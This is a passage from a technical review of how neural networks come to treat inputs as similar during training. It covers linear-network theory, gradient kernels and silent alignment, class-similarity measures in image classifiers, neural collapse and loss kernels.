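Between splits, the network partly assigns items properties they don't have. Suppose barking is one of four properties that only the dog has. Once the network has learned only what the items have in common, it gives barking a value near 0.25 for all four items, since one of the four barks. When animals separate from plants, the value rises towards 0.5 for both animals, since one of the two barks. For the cat, it peaks at about 0.42 around 2.4T, then falls back to the correct value of 0 as the dog–cat mode grows.

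The total error falls the whole time, because the gains on other properties outweigh this loss. Saxe and colleagues show the same pattern for the prediction that a salmon can fly, and prove that it never occurs in the single-layer network. They connect it with children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. McClelland, Rogers and colleagues, in a chapter also called *Semantic Cognition*, likewise describe young children attributing to objects properties that they don't have. For someone studying checkpoints, a rise in one particular error can therefore be a sign that a broad cluster has formed and has yet to split. (Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used the same kind of network to measure how training examples influence one another.)

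### What the order depends on

The network learns modes in order of strength, so broad distinctions come first only if they are the strongest. Saxe and colleagues show that broader distinctions are always stronger in data from a simple branching process, in which properties pass down a tree and occasionally flip along a branch. But a finer distinction can be stronger if close relatives tend to have opposite properties. For example, if each item has a similarity of 1 with itself, −0.5 with its closest relative and 0 with the rest, the squared strength is proportional to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the broad distinction and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the fine one, so the network learns the fine one first. The paper suggests this could explain why people often name things at an intermediate level, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin".

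A small change in the data can also change the grouping. In the paper's example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, adding one property that the canary and the rose share leaves the upper two levels of the hierarchy similar but regroups the items at the lowest levels, placing the canary beside the rose. The salmon's position changes too, even though its own properties stay the same.

Some categories are too weak to emerge at all. If a category's properties occur with probability p in its members and q everywhere else, the network recovers it only when

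$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}>1$$

where the category has K_o of the N_o items and K_f of the N_f properties, all in the limit of large datasets. When the first factor is 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties scores 1.26 and just passes.

Correlated inputs can make the network learn fine distinctions before broad ones, even if the properties form a perfect tree. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the learning curve in which a mode ends at s/d, where d is how much the inputs vary along it. Its speed still depends on s. Suppose the animal–plant mode has to end at 2 and the dog–cat mode at 1, as before, but the animals' inputs look much like the plants', so that d is 0.25 for the broad distinction and 1 for the fine one.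 Then s is 0.5 for the broad distinction and 1 for the fine one, so the broad distinction reaches half its final size at 7.60T, long after the fine one does at 3.45T. This formula applies only if the similarities among inputs and among outputs have the same underlying patterns. Otherwise the modes interact and can't be described by separate curves.

Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from large random weights. Both produced the correct outputs, but their hidden similarity matrices differed. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solve a wider range of cases, in which one layer can start much stronger than the other, though they still assume uncorrelated inputs. In their solution, the pace at which the network learns a mode of strength s depends on √(s² + λ²/4) instead of s, where λ measures the difference between the layers. For modes of strength 2 and 1, the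 values are 2 and 1 when λ is 0, but 10.20 and 10.05 when λ is 20 or −20, so the network learns the two modes at almost the same time. If the first layer is the stronger one, the second can learn the task while the hidden activations hardly change and no clusters split in the hidden layer.

The order in which categories separate also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of the optimiser Muon, and finds that all modes grow at the same rate until they are complete. The weakest modes therefore finish first, so the dog would separate fully from the cat before the animals had separated fully from the plants. Noise from training on small batches has less effect. In a six-layer linear network, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that the same stages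 occur, but later. The theory is incomplete even for linear networks. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives a case in which learning does not happen in stages even though the layers are balanced and the modes are separate, and it leaves open whether stages always occur when the modes interact.

### Nonlinear networks and language

Practical networks are nonlinear, and a linear one can't, for example, make the meaning of an input depend on its context. The broad-to-fine order doesn't require linearity, since Rogers and McClelland first saw it in a nonlinear network, but the exact timing of the splits may not carry over to nonlinear networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) keeps much of the mathematics by treating networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, as assemblies of linear modules. *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer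 neural networks* (2026) also finds learning in stages, but proves that the components a network has already learned continue to affect how it learns the next. In such a network, one can't calculate when a split will happen from the strength of that distinction alone.

The initial merger also seems to carry over. Rubruck and colleagues prove that linear networks with bias terms, adjustable constants that don't depend on the input, first learn to give the average output for every input. They found the same stage in convolutional image networks trained on a hierarchy of handwritten digits, and signs of it in people who practised a similar task over three days. So a model may already have learned something, such as the average output, at an early checkpoint where all inputs look alike.

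The evidence for language models is mixed. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies similar mathematics to a model trained on simplified children's stories. Together, the strongest dimensions identify verbs, and adding weaker ones distinguishes tense and aspect. The paper reports that the model learns broader categories faster, as the linear network does.

*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) reports a learning order closer to the opposite. It applies sparse autoencoders, which break activations into components called features, to checkpoints of a model trained on English and Japanese. Features that respond to particular tokens appeared before features for more abstract concepts. The model also learned meanings within each language before it linked corresponding words across the two.

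The late link between languages needn't contradict the linear theory. Saxe and colleagues also consider properties that cut across a tree, such as male and female. If language is a strong mode and meaning is a weaker one that cuts across it, words would first separate by language, and translations would move closer together later. The shift from tokens to concepts is harder to reconcile with broad-to-fine learning. But the study sampled 100 features at each checkpoint and classified what they respond to, rather than measuring similarities between a fixed set of inputs. A model could separate verbs from nouns early without a single feature for "verb".

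## Gradient similarity before the loss falls

The formula for the linear network assumes starting weights that hardly mix the patterns in the data. Random weights mix them, so training has to separate them first, and the predictions may barely improve during this phase. Researchers have studied this phase mostly with the gradient kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another.

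### From one training step to a kernel

Suppose a network has a single output f(x), and training minimises half the squared error, ½(f(x) − y)², where y is the correct answer. A step on input x with learning rate η changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,(f(x)-y)\,\nabla f(x)$$

where the gradient ∇f(x) lists how strongly the output for x reacts to each weight. The same change in the weights also moves the output for another input, x′. If the step is small, that output changes by approximately

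$$\nabla f(x')\cdot\Delta w=-\eta\,k(x',x)\,(f(x)-y),\qquad k(x',x)=\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

The number k(x′, x) is the gradient kernel. In the earlier network with two weights per word, k is 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20 for "Tuesday" with itself and 1 + 1 = 2 for "Friday" with "Tuesday". This is why a step that raised Tuesday's output by 0.20 raised Friday's by only 0.02.

When training uses many examples at once, their effects add up, so the kernel and the current errors together determine how every output changes in the next small step. If two inputs have identical gradients, no small step can move their outputs apart. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a positive definite kernel matrix rules this out for a whole training set, because some change in the weights can then correct any given pattern of errors.

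The kernel also grows with the gradients, so all its values can rise during training without any change in which inputs are alike. Charpiat and colleagues therefore divide by the lengths of both gradients, which gives a cosine between −1 and 1. For "Tuesday" and "Friday" it is 2/20 = 0.1. A network with d outputs has a d × d table for each pair of inputs, and they normalise this table and average its diagonal. This takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, so they suggest combining the outputs into one that compares the right class with all the others. Unlike researchers who use the covariance of losses, they leave the loss out of the measure so that label errors don't affect the similarities.

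### Counting an input's neighbours

Charpiat and colleagues use the normalised kernel to estimate how many neighbours an input has. One way is to count the inputs whose similarity to it is at least 0.9, say. Their preferred estimate needs no threshold and simply adds up the similarities:

$$N(x)=\sum_{x'}\frac{\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')}{\|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|\nabla f(x')\|}$$

An input counts as one neighbour of itself, so "Tuesday" has 1.1 neighbours among the two words. The sum takes little compute because one can add up all the normalised gradients first and then take a single dot product for each input, without comparing every pair.

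In one test, small networks were trained to reproduce a sine wave from 2,048 points. Doubling the wave's frequency roughly halved the number of each point's neighbours, as expected if the network had to distinguish points that lie closer together. Within a wave, points had fewer neighbours where the curve bent most sharply.

They then applied the measure to their networks for aligning building maps with satellite images. Training had three rounds, and after each round they used the trained network to correct the maps for the next. They compared 3,045 image patches, using one network per round. Comparing one pair took about half a second, so comparing all pairs would have taken almost four weeks, but counting neighbours took less than an hour.

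The counts rose in round 2, when all 20 patches they examined in detail were closer to nearly everything else, and fell again in round 3. They suspect that training in round 2 had not fully converged, which would have left a shared component in all the gradients and raised every similarity by about the same amount. Subtracting the average gradient, as one centres activations, would help check this. Apart from this shift, they see fewer close neighbours each round, possibly because the networks learned finer distinctions.

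These changes are hard to compare with performance. The main text describes the error as falling steadily over the rounds, but according to the appendix there was no further alignment in round 3. Three networks trained on successively corrected maps are also a poor substitute for checkpoints from one run.

### Why very wide networks keep a fixed kernel

In the infinite-width limit, under a common way of scaling the weights, the kernel doesn't change at all. Suppose a network adds up the contributions of N neurons and divides the sum by √N. The output can change by 1 if each weight changes by only about 1/√N, because each of the N neurons then moves the output by about 1/N. With a million neurons, each weight changes by about a thousandth. The kernel is an average over the neurons of products of these weights, so it also changes by no more than a few thousandths.

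Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) explain in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* that if the kernel is fixed, training the network is equivalent to training its linear approximation around the starting weights, and the similarities come from the architecture and the random start, not from the data. No clusters would form under this measure, however good the predictions became. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) claims a similar result for fine-tuning pretrained language models, if they are wide enough. The fixed similarities would then be those acquired in pretraining.

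Networks of practical width usually change their kernels, which is one sign that they are learning features. For example, when each cluster of inputs follows its own rule, many neurons specialise in a single cluster, which helps the networks predict better than a method with a fixed kernel (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026, *Revenge of Monosemanticity*). Even extremely wide networks can learn features under some ways of scaling the weights, as Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) note in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*.

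### Silent alignment

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) report in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* that if the initial weights are small, a changing kernel can take on its final pattern before the loss has fallen appreciably. After that, the kernel only grows in size. They call this silent alignment.

The simplest case is a two-layer linear network with one output, a·Wx, where W is the first layer and the vector a the second. The target is s times β·x, where β is a direction in the input space and s is the strength of the signal. The inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions. The gradient kernel is

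$$k(x,x')=(Wx)\cdot(Wx')+\|a\|^2\,x\cdot x'$$

The first term is the dot product of the hidden activations, which can come to reflect the task. The second is the rescaled similarity of the raw inputs.

At the start, all outputs are close to zero, so the error on each example is almost exactly the target, up to sign. Training therefore changes W only along β, in proportion to a, and changes a in proportion to W's part along β. Each speeds up the other, and both grow exponentially at a rate s, while the rest of W stays at its tiny initial size. After a few multiples of 1/s, the part along β dominates. This time doesn't depend on how small the initial weights were, because only the ratio between the parts matters. But the output becomes large only after the weights do, which takes a time proportional to log(s/σ²)/s, where σ² is the initial variance of the weights.

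Suppose the inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the target is the first number. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same target but are at right angles, so with many hidden neurons their normalised kernel starts near 0, and it rises to 1/3 by the end of training. For (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which have opposite targets, it falls from near 0 to −1/3. Let s be 1, and let the squared size of a, and of W along each input direction, start at a millionth. The similarities are then 90 per cent of the way to their final values by time 1.6, when the outputs have reached only 13 millionths of their targets. The loss halves at time 6.8. If the squared sizes start another million times smaller, the similarities still reach 90 per cent at time 1.6, but the loss halves at time 13.7.

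Whether similarity changes before the loss falls depends on the measure, however. Without normalisation, the kernel between (1, 1) and (1, −1) reaches half its final value at time 7.3, after the loss has halved. The cosine between the hidden activations also ignores overall size, and it completes 90 per cent of its rise from 0 to 1 by time 1.8. The early change therefore appears in any measure that ignores size and responds to the pattern, not only in gradient similarity, as long as the checkpoints start early enough.

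### Conditions and experiments

Alignment and growth separate cleanly only under several conditions. In networks with more than two layers, smaller initial weights slow alignment as well as growth, so the phases separate less cleanly, although alignment still came first in the simulations by Atanasov and colleagues. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a similar limitation for two-layer networks. As the initial weights shrink to zero, alignment becomes instantaneous compared with growth only if the speed at which the weights change direction doesn't depend on their size.

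With several outputs, silent alignment requires the weakest pattern to align before the strongest starts to reduce the loss. In the earlier example with a dog, a cat, an oak and a rose, the patterns had strengths of 4, 2 and 1. By Atanasov and colleagues' rule, the weakest aligns over about T, the time constant, and the strongest starts to grow at about 2T. That gap is too small to guarantee silent alignment, but smaller initial weights would widen it.

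Whitening matters because the network first aligns with the correlation between inputs and targets, whose direction can differ from the correct one when the inputs aren't whitened. Suppose the target is the sum of two input numbers and the second has nine times the variance of the first. The first layer then aligns with a direction about 39 degrees away from the correct one and rotates toward the correct one as the loss falls. The kernel's pattern is therefore still changing while performance improves.

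To follow this in trained networks, Atanasov and colleagues compute the cosine between the kernel matrix and a table of the pairwise products of the targets. If the targets are 1 for one class and −1 for the other, the table has 1 for pairs from the same class and −1 for pairs from different classes. In the four-input example, this alignment score rises from 0.71 to 0.89.

They trained a two-layer network with ReLU units on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The score levelled off at around time 50, but the loss and the size of the kernel only began to change at around 300. Anyone who saved checkpoints only from the first drop in the loss onward would have missed the whole reorganisation. The same order appeared with 1,000 whitened photographs from two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and in a larger convolutional network trained on 100 such photographs.

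With less thorough whitening, the score took longer to settle and kept changing while the loss fell. These were small two-class tasks with inputs prepared to suit the theory. They show that when the initial weights are small and the inputs nearly white, similarity can reorganise before performance improves, but not how common this is in ordinary training.

### How fast the kernel changes in ordinary training

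Fort and colleagues had measured kernels under more usual conditions a year earlier. They trained ResNet20, a convolutional network, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Their kernel distance is 1 minus the cosine between two checkpoints' kernel matrices, so, like CKA, it doesn't show which images moved together or apart. The kernel's speed is the distance between checkpoints 0.4 epochs apart, divided by that interval.

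The kernel changed very quickly in the first two or three epochs, then slowly but steadily. The pattern was the same with a constant learning rate, so it was not just a result of lowering the rate late in training, as developers usually do.

The fast phase also affected the final network. Fort and colleagues copied the network at various epochs and continued training the copies on different random batches. Copies made after the first few epochs ended in the same region of low loss, and error did not rise along the straight line between their weights. Earlier copies ended in different regions, and their final kernels differed more. So the random order of the data in the first few epochs partly determines which images the final network treats as alike.

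They also tested how useful the kernel was at different stages of training. They trained the network normally up to some epoch, then switched to training its linear approximation, which freezes the kernel. With the kernel from epoch 3 or 4, the error was at least three times lower than with the initial kernel. With the kernel from somewhere between epochs 30 and 90, the error matched that reached after the full 200 epochs. Most of the useful change in similarity therefore happened in the first half of training. But this doesn't establish silent alignment, because image classifiers also usually improve fastest in their first epochs, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes began first.

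### What later studies have changed

Martin and colleagues have since strengthened the theoretical support for silent alignment by solving a two-layer linear network that has to learn a very large number of patterns, starting with a random first layer and a second layer of zeros. The time alignment takes again doesn't depend on the initial scale ρ, while a pattern of strength c starts to reduce the loss at about log(1/ρ)/(2c). When ρ is 10⁻⁸, that is 4.6 for a strength of 2 and 9.2 for a strength of 1. If many patterns have almost the same strength, the network takes much longer to separate them. Martin and colleagues also expect the early alignment to occur without whitening. This is compatible with the earlier result because the early alignment is with the correlation between inputs and targets, and the network may still have to correct the direction later.

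*Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) reports experiments with several sizes of initial weights. In all of them, alignment was already high when the loss started to fall and changed little afterwards.

Large learning rates complicate this picture, because the theory assumes tiny steps. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. With large steps, the sharpness of the loss (how steeply it curves in its steepest direction) rises to a limit set by the learning rate and then fluctuates around it. The alignment score rose mainly when the sharpness was falling, by 0.003 to 0.007 per step. When the sharpness was rising, the score gained at most 0.0003 per step and sometimes fell. In a vision transformer, the score rose in a staircase pattern, with one rise for each fall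 in sharpness.

Jiang and colleagues stopped training all the networks at about the same loss, but those trained with larger learning rates also ended with higher alignment. The kernel can therefore keep aligning long after the loss starts to fall, and two checkpoints with equal loss can have different similarities.

*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) also supports fast early change. It tracks the kernel of 10 fixed inputs over 800 epochs as an image model learns to fill in missing parts of its input. The kernel approached its reference value steeply in the first 50 epochs, and plots of the kernel matrix looked the same from epoch 219 on. Fort and colleagues, by contrast, found slow change until the end of training. The models and tasks differ. Slow changes in finer groups of inputs could also easily go unnoticed with only 10 inputs, which make 45 pairs.

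The kernel can change quickly without becoming more aligned with the labels. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) finds that, on standard image datasets, the kernel's main directions rotate almost as much as possible early in training and less later, while its alignment with the labels barely changes. An alignment score compares the kernel only with the labels, so it may barely change when images regroup within a class. To detect such regrouping, a researcher has to look at the similarities between individual images or classes.

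## Class similarity in image classifiers

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, so researchers can study which classes it treats as similar rather than comparing single images. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (Filus and Żarski, 2026) tracks these class similarities through training and compares them with the networks' mistakes and the meanings of the class names.

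### Three matrices of classes

The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each class. To compute an image's "tabby cat" score, the network multiplies the image's activations in the layer below by the tabby weights and adds up the results. If two classes' weights point in nearly the same direction, the same images score highly for both. The network class similarity matrix therefore holds the cosine between the weights of every pair of classes, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Computing it requires no probe set and takes very little time.

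A second matrix records how often the network confuses one class with another. Its entry for "dog" and "wolf" is the share of dog images that the network labels as wolves, which can differ from the share of wolf images it labels as dogs. The third matrix is a fixed reference for semantic similarity, taken from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. Two classes are more similar the shorter the path between them in that hierarchy.

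To compare two of these matrices, Filus and Żarski leave out the diagonals, rescale the remaining entries to run from 0 to 1, and take the cosine between the two lists of numbers. They call the result the similarity alignment index. The index needs a baseline because all the numbers are positive, so even two unrelated lists spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75. The networks' best scores for agreement between class weights and WordNet, which lay between 0.80 and about 0.84, therefore show less agreement than they seem to.

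### A surge, then refinement

Filus and Żarski trained six networks from scratch for 400 epochs on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes. Two were standard convolutional networks (ResNet18 and MobileNetV2) and two were vision transformers (ViT-B and SwinV2-T), which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The other two, ConvNeXt-T and MaxViT-T, combine ideas from both designs. All six went through the same three phases, which also appeared when Filus and Żarski repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100.

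In the first phase, similar classes quickly move closer together and dissimilar ones move apart. The average similarity between a class and the closest 5 per cent of the other classes peaked at around epoch 15 in the convolutional networks and around epoch 40 in the transformers. By epoch 5, ResNet18's matrix already had two clear blocks, one for animals and one for artefacts, while SwinV2's were still faint. In the second phase, the closest classes move apart again, and agreement with WordNet falls slightly. In the third, the similarities hardly change.

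Agreement with WordNet improved most in roughly the first 25 epochs, whereas accuracy and loss kept improving substantially until somewhere between epochs 50 and 100. All three improved from the start, so the earlier levelling off of WordNet agreement doesn't establish that similarity changed first. A network can also agree fairly well with WordNet once it separates animals from artefacts, but to be accurate it has to pick the right class out of 100.

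A fairer comparison would also measure accuracy on broad categories. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) did this for networks trained on ImageNet by replacing each predicted class with its broader WordNet category, so that a bulldog labelled as a spitz counts as a correctly recognised dog. Because guessing is easier with fewer categories, the study also sorted the classes into random groups of the same sizes as a control, and it divided each accuracy by its own best value. Accuracy on the broad categories neared its maximum in the early epochs, well before accuracy on the specific classes. The apparent lead of similarity over accuracy might therefore disappear if both were measured at the same level. Learning broad categories first matches the progressive differentiation of the linear network, although these networks are nonlinear and their images are far from uncorrelated.

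During training, the networks' mistakes changed more slowly than their weights. At epoch 5, MobileNetV2 labelled a clear picture of a missile as a Dalmatian. By epoch 50 it mostly confused related classes, such as two breeds of dog, and by epoch 299 many of its remaining errors involved odd images, such as a dog inside a plastic box, or wrong labels in the dataset. Filus and Żarski track this change with a score based on ranking the wrong classes by their similarity to the right one. The score is near 1 if the network always picks the closest wrong class and about 0.5 if it picks wrong classes at random. With WordNet as the reference, the score peaked and then declined to around 0.75. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that the networks got worse, because the easy confusions had disappeared and hard images made up more of the remaining errors.

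### When a failing network scores well

To see whether these patterns depend on successful training, Filus and Żarski trained ViT-B again with a much higher learning rate. This "bad" network remained very inaccurate, and its loss barely fell. Its agreement scores jumped briefly, dropped suddenly and then rose slowly until the end of training. Filus and Żarski set the first jump aside and describe an initial drop in similarity and then stable growth, two phases that occur only in the failing network.

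Some of the measures barely differed between the networks. The average similarity between classes followed nearly the same curve in both. More surprisingly, the bad network ended with a higher score than the good one for agreement with WordNet. The appendix says this was the score based on class weights, but it also describes that score as much lower in the bad network. Its explanation, that a good network makes few mistakes and so has a nearly empty confusion matrix, fits the score based on confusions better.

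The agreement score can rank random mistakes above sensible ones. Suppose the rescaled WordNet similarities of "dog" to "wolf", "cat", "horse" and "car" are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. A good network that mistakes dogs only for wolves has confusions of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and it scores 0.80. A bad network that mistakes dogs for all four equally often has confusions of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and it scores 0.90. The bad network scores higher because it has a positive confusion value for every class with a positive WordNet similarity. A correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, would give the good network 0.93 and the bad one no credit, because the bad network's confusion values don't vary.

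High agreement with semantic similarity therefore doesn't by itself show that a network is good. The ranking of mistakes was more informative, because the bad network's wrong answers were on average about halfway down the list, close to what random choice would give. Filus and Żarski propose using their scores to choose between networks of similar accuracy. Four of their six networks had almost the same test accuracy but differed in agreement. The scores might identify the network whose mistakes are easier to understand, but Filus and Żarski don't show that such a network is better in any other way, and they compare only one good network with one bad one.

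### Comparing every epoch with every other

Class matrices depend on the last layer and on the chosen classes. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* instead maps how each layer of a network changes over 4,000 epochs, most of which come after the network has fitted its training images. A map has a row and a column for each sampled epoch, and each cell is the CKA between the layer's activations at the two epochs, computed on 2,048 test images for the CIFAR-10 experiments. The diagonal is always 1, and a bright square along it marks a period in which the activations stayed similar. An edge between two squares marks a rapid change.

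The main experiments used ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16. Up to three squares appeared, which the paper matches to three phases of training: learning general patterns, memorising atypical or mislabelled images, and continuing to train after the fit is perfect. In ViT-B/16, the squares were clear and the layers changed together. In ResNet-18, the squares matched the phases in only some layers. They were sharper with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps, than with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

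The squares match the phases partly because the researchers placed the boundary between the first two phases by hand while looking at the maps. That boundary's agreement with the edge of a square is therefore weak evidence. The boundary between the second and third phases is independent of the maps, because the researchers set it where the training error falls below 0.1 per cent.

Such maps need a second measure, because a layer that resembles its starting state hasn't necessarily lost what the network needs. In ResNet-18 trained with Adam, the first layer eventually became more similar to an untrained layer than to its own state at the epochs with low test error. The effect disappeared when the researchers effectively switched off Adam's adaptive steps. They also trained simple classifiers on the layer's activations at each epoch and compared the classifiers' decisions. By this measure,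 the layer also moved back towards its random start, but only temporarily. Throughout this return, the network still classified its training images almost perfectly.

### Neural collapse

Activations keep changing after the training error reaches zero. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that those of the last layer then approach a very simple arrangement, which they call neural collapse. It has four parts:

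- The activations of all training images in a class draw together at the class average.
- The class averages, once centred, become equally long and equally far apart.
- The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network ends up choosing the class whose average is closest to the image's activations.

The second part fixes the similarity between any two classes. If C centred averages have length 1, they add up to zero, and if every pair has the same angle θ, then

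$$0=\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{C}u_i\Big\|^2=C+C(C-1)\cos\theta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\cos\theta=-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

where u_i is the average of class i. With 100 classes, every cosine is about −0.01.

Collapse would erase the similarity between related classes. In the earlier linear network, which learned the properties of a dog, a cat, an oak and a rose, the final centred cosine is 0 between dog and cat and −0.5 between dog and oak. In a collapsed classifier with the same four classes, both cosines are −1/3, so the dog is no more like the cat than like the oak. This is probably because the linear network had to predict properties that the dog and the cat share, whereas a classifier's labels make every wrong class equally wrong.

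Papyan and colleagues trained three types of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets with equally many training images per class. They used SGD for 300 or 350 epochs, and the networks moved towards collapse in all 21 combinations. Much of this change in similarity happened after the networks had learned to classify their training images. Test accuracy still rose in 18 combinations, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, it fell for two of the three networks, by 1.0 and 2.7 points. The improvement and the collapse happened over the same epochs, but this doesn't establish that one caused the other.

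Malashin and colleagues observed learning that progressed from broad categories to specific classes. They see collapse as the last stage of this process, when each cluster contains a single class and the relations between classes have disappeared. They report that some signs of collapse appear earlier for broad categories than for specific classes.

### Structure inside collapsed classes

Most theoretical explanations of collapse treat each image's last-layer activations as if training could set them to any value. Under that assumption, only the labels, not the images, determine the final arrangement of the activations. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) tested this by giving networks labels that didn't match the natural groups in the images.

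In one study, researchers merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. By the usual measures, the network's activations collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to recover ten labels from the activations, then trained a simple classifier on those labels. It reached over 93 per cent accuracy on the original ten classes, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 epochs.

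Both findings can hold because the usual measure compares the spread within a class with the distance between classes. Suppose airplanes have activations near (10, 0.1) and dogs near (10, −0.1), and other images are at least about 10 units away. The cosine between the two groups is 0.9998, and together they look like a single point compared with the distance to other images. But if the activations within each group vary by only 0.01, a classifier can separate them easily.

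Which structure survives depends on how different the images are. When Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on the 20 natural superclasses of CIFAR-100, bicycles mixed together with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, while buses and trains stayed separate from bicycles. The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG.

These experiments concern differences within a label. Another of their experiments addresses more directly whether similarity between labels survives. They split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two, giving 20 labels. The activations first formed ten clusters. By the end of training, the network had separated the 20 labels, but the two halves of each original class were still closer to each other than to the rest. Random halves of one class are an extreme case of related classes, so this is only indirect evidence about classes such as dogs and cats.

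### How complete is the collapse?

Researchers now disagree more about how far networks move towards collapse than about whether they do. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks about 3,900 times, varying the optimiser, learning rate, momentum and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). They found that weight decay was necessary for collapse in runs of practical length, and that how the optimiser applies it matters. Adam adds the pull to the gradient before it adapts the step size, while AdamW, a common variant, shrinks the weights directly.

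For a network trained for 200 epochs on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the measures changed as follows from their values before training:

| Optimiser | Spread within classes | Deviation from equal spacing |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | −99.3% | −63.0% |
| Adam | −99.5% | −63.9% |
| AdamW | −97.2% | −32.4% |

Images of the same class thus drew together almost completely with all three optimisers, but the classes became only partly equally spaced, so related classes could still be more alike than unrelated ones. Zhao and colleagues argue that AdamW doesn't lead to collapse at all. Full collapse requires the classes' weight vectors to add up to zero, and with AdamW their sum grew during training. It is less certain whether the other optimisers lead to full collapse, because the measures usually level off above zero in finite training runs and there is no agreed threshold for collapse.

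*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) also considers collapse well documented but notes that standard training doesn't enforce it. Most of the evidence comes from training images, as *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, so a probe set of new images may keep more of its structure. The kind of label can also change the outcome. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained to match pictures of organisms with their places in the biological hierarchy, across 952,000 classes. After extensive training, its representations of individuals within a species still differed, in directions at right angles to the differences between species.

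The agreement score of Filus and Żarski can't show how far a network has collapsed, because it rescales each matrix. If the highest and lowest cosines between classes shrink from 0.3 and −0.1 to 0 and −0.02, they become 1 and 0 after rescaling in both cases. A network could therefore lose most of its class similarity while its agreement with WordNet stayed the same. The spread of the unscaled cosines would show the loss. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) uses this spread between class weights as a practical proxy for the geometry of collapse. In Filus and Żarski's networks, the closest classes moved apart and the most distant ones moved closer after the initial surge, which is consistent with partial collapse.

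## Images whose losses move together

The matrices of class similarity describe only the last layer of a classifier. The gradient kernel covers every weight, but it also depends on the relative sizes of the weights in different layers. In the earlier two-word network, "Tuesday" and "Friday" each had weights of 1 and 1, the shared multipliers were 3 and 3, and the normalised gradient similarity of the two words was 0.1. With word weights of 3 and 3 and multipliers of 1 and 1, both outputs would still be 6, but the similarity would be 0.9.

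A large network has a vast number of weight settings that give the same loss, and training reaches one of them partly by chance. Adam and colleagues therefore perturb the weights and measure the similarity between inputs over a neighbourhood of good settings instead of at a single point. Their loss kernel is a matrix containing the covariance between each pair of inputs' losses across that neighbourhood.

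### Sampling good weights near a checkpoint

Ideally, the neighbourhood would contain every weight setting whose loss is at most slightly higher than the checkpoint's. Nobody can list such a set in millions of dimensions, so Adam and colleagues replace its sharp boundary with a probability distribution, the localised posterior:

$$p(w)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(-n\beta\,\bar L(w)\big)\cdot\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w-w^*\|^2\Big)$$

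Here w* is the checkpoint's weights and L̄ is the average training loss. The first factor favours weights with low loss, and nβ determines how strongly. The second is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the checkpoint, and the localisation strength γ determines how narrow it is. The distribution comes from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which uses it to estimate how complex a trained network is.

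For their image network, Adam and colleagues set nβ to 20 and γ to 4,000. With these values, a rise of 0.05 in the average loss makes a weight setting about 2.7 times less likely. If the loss were flat, each weight would vary around its trained value with a standard deviation of 1/√4,000, or about 0.016. The Gaussian has the same width for every weight, whatever the weight's typical size, so the measure still depends somewhat on how the network's computation is divided between layers. Adam and colleagues hope that a future version, defined for an unlimited amount of data, will remove this dependence.

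To draw weights from the distribution, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise. Each step uses a small random batch B of training examples:

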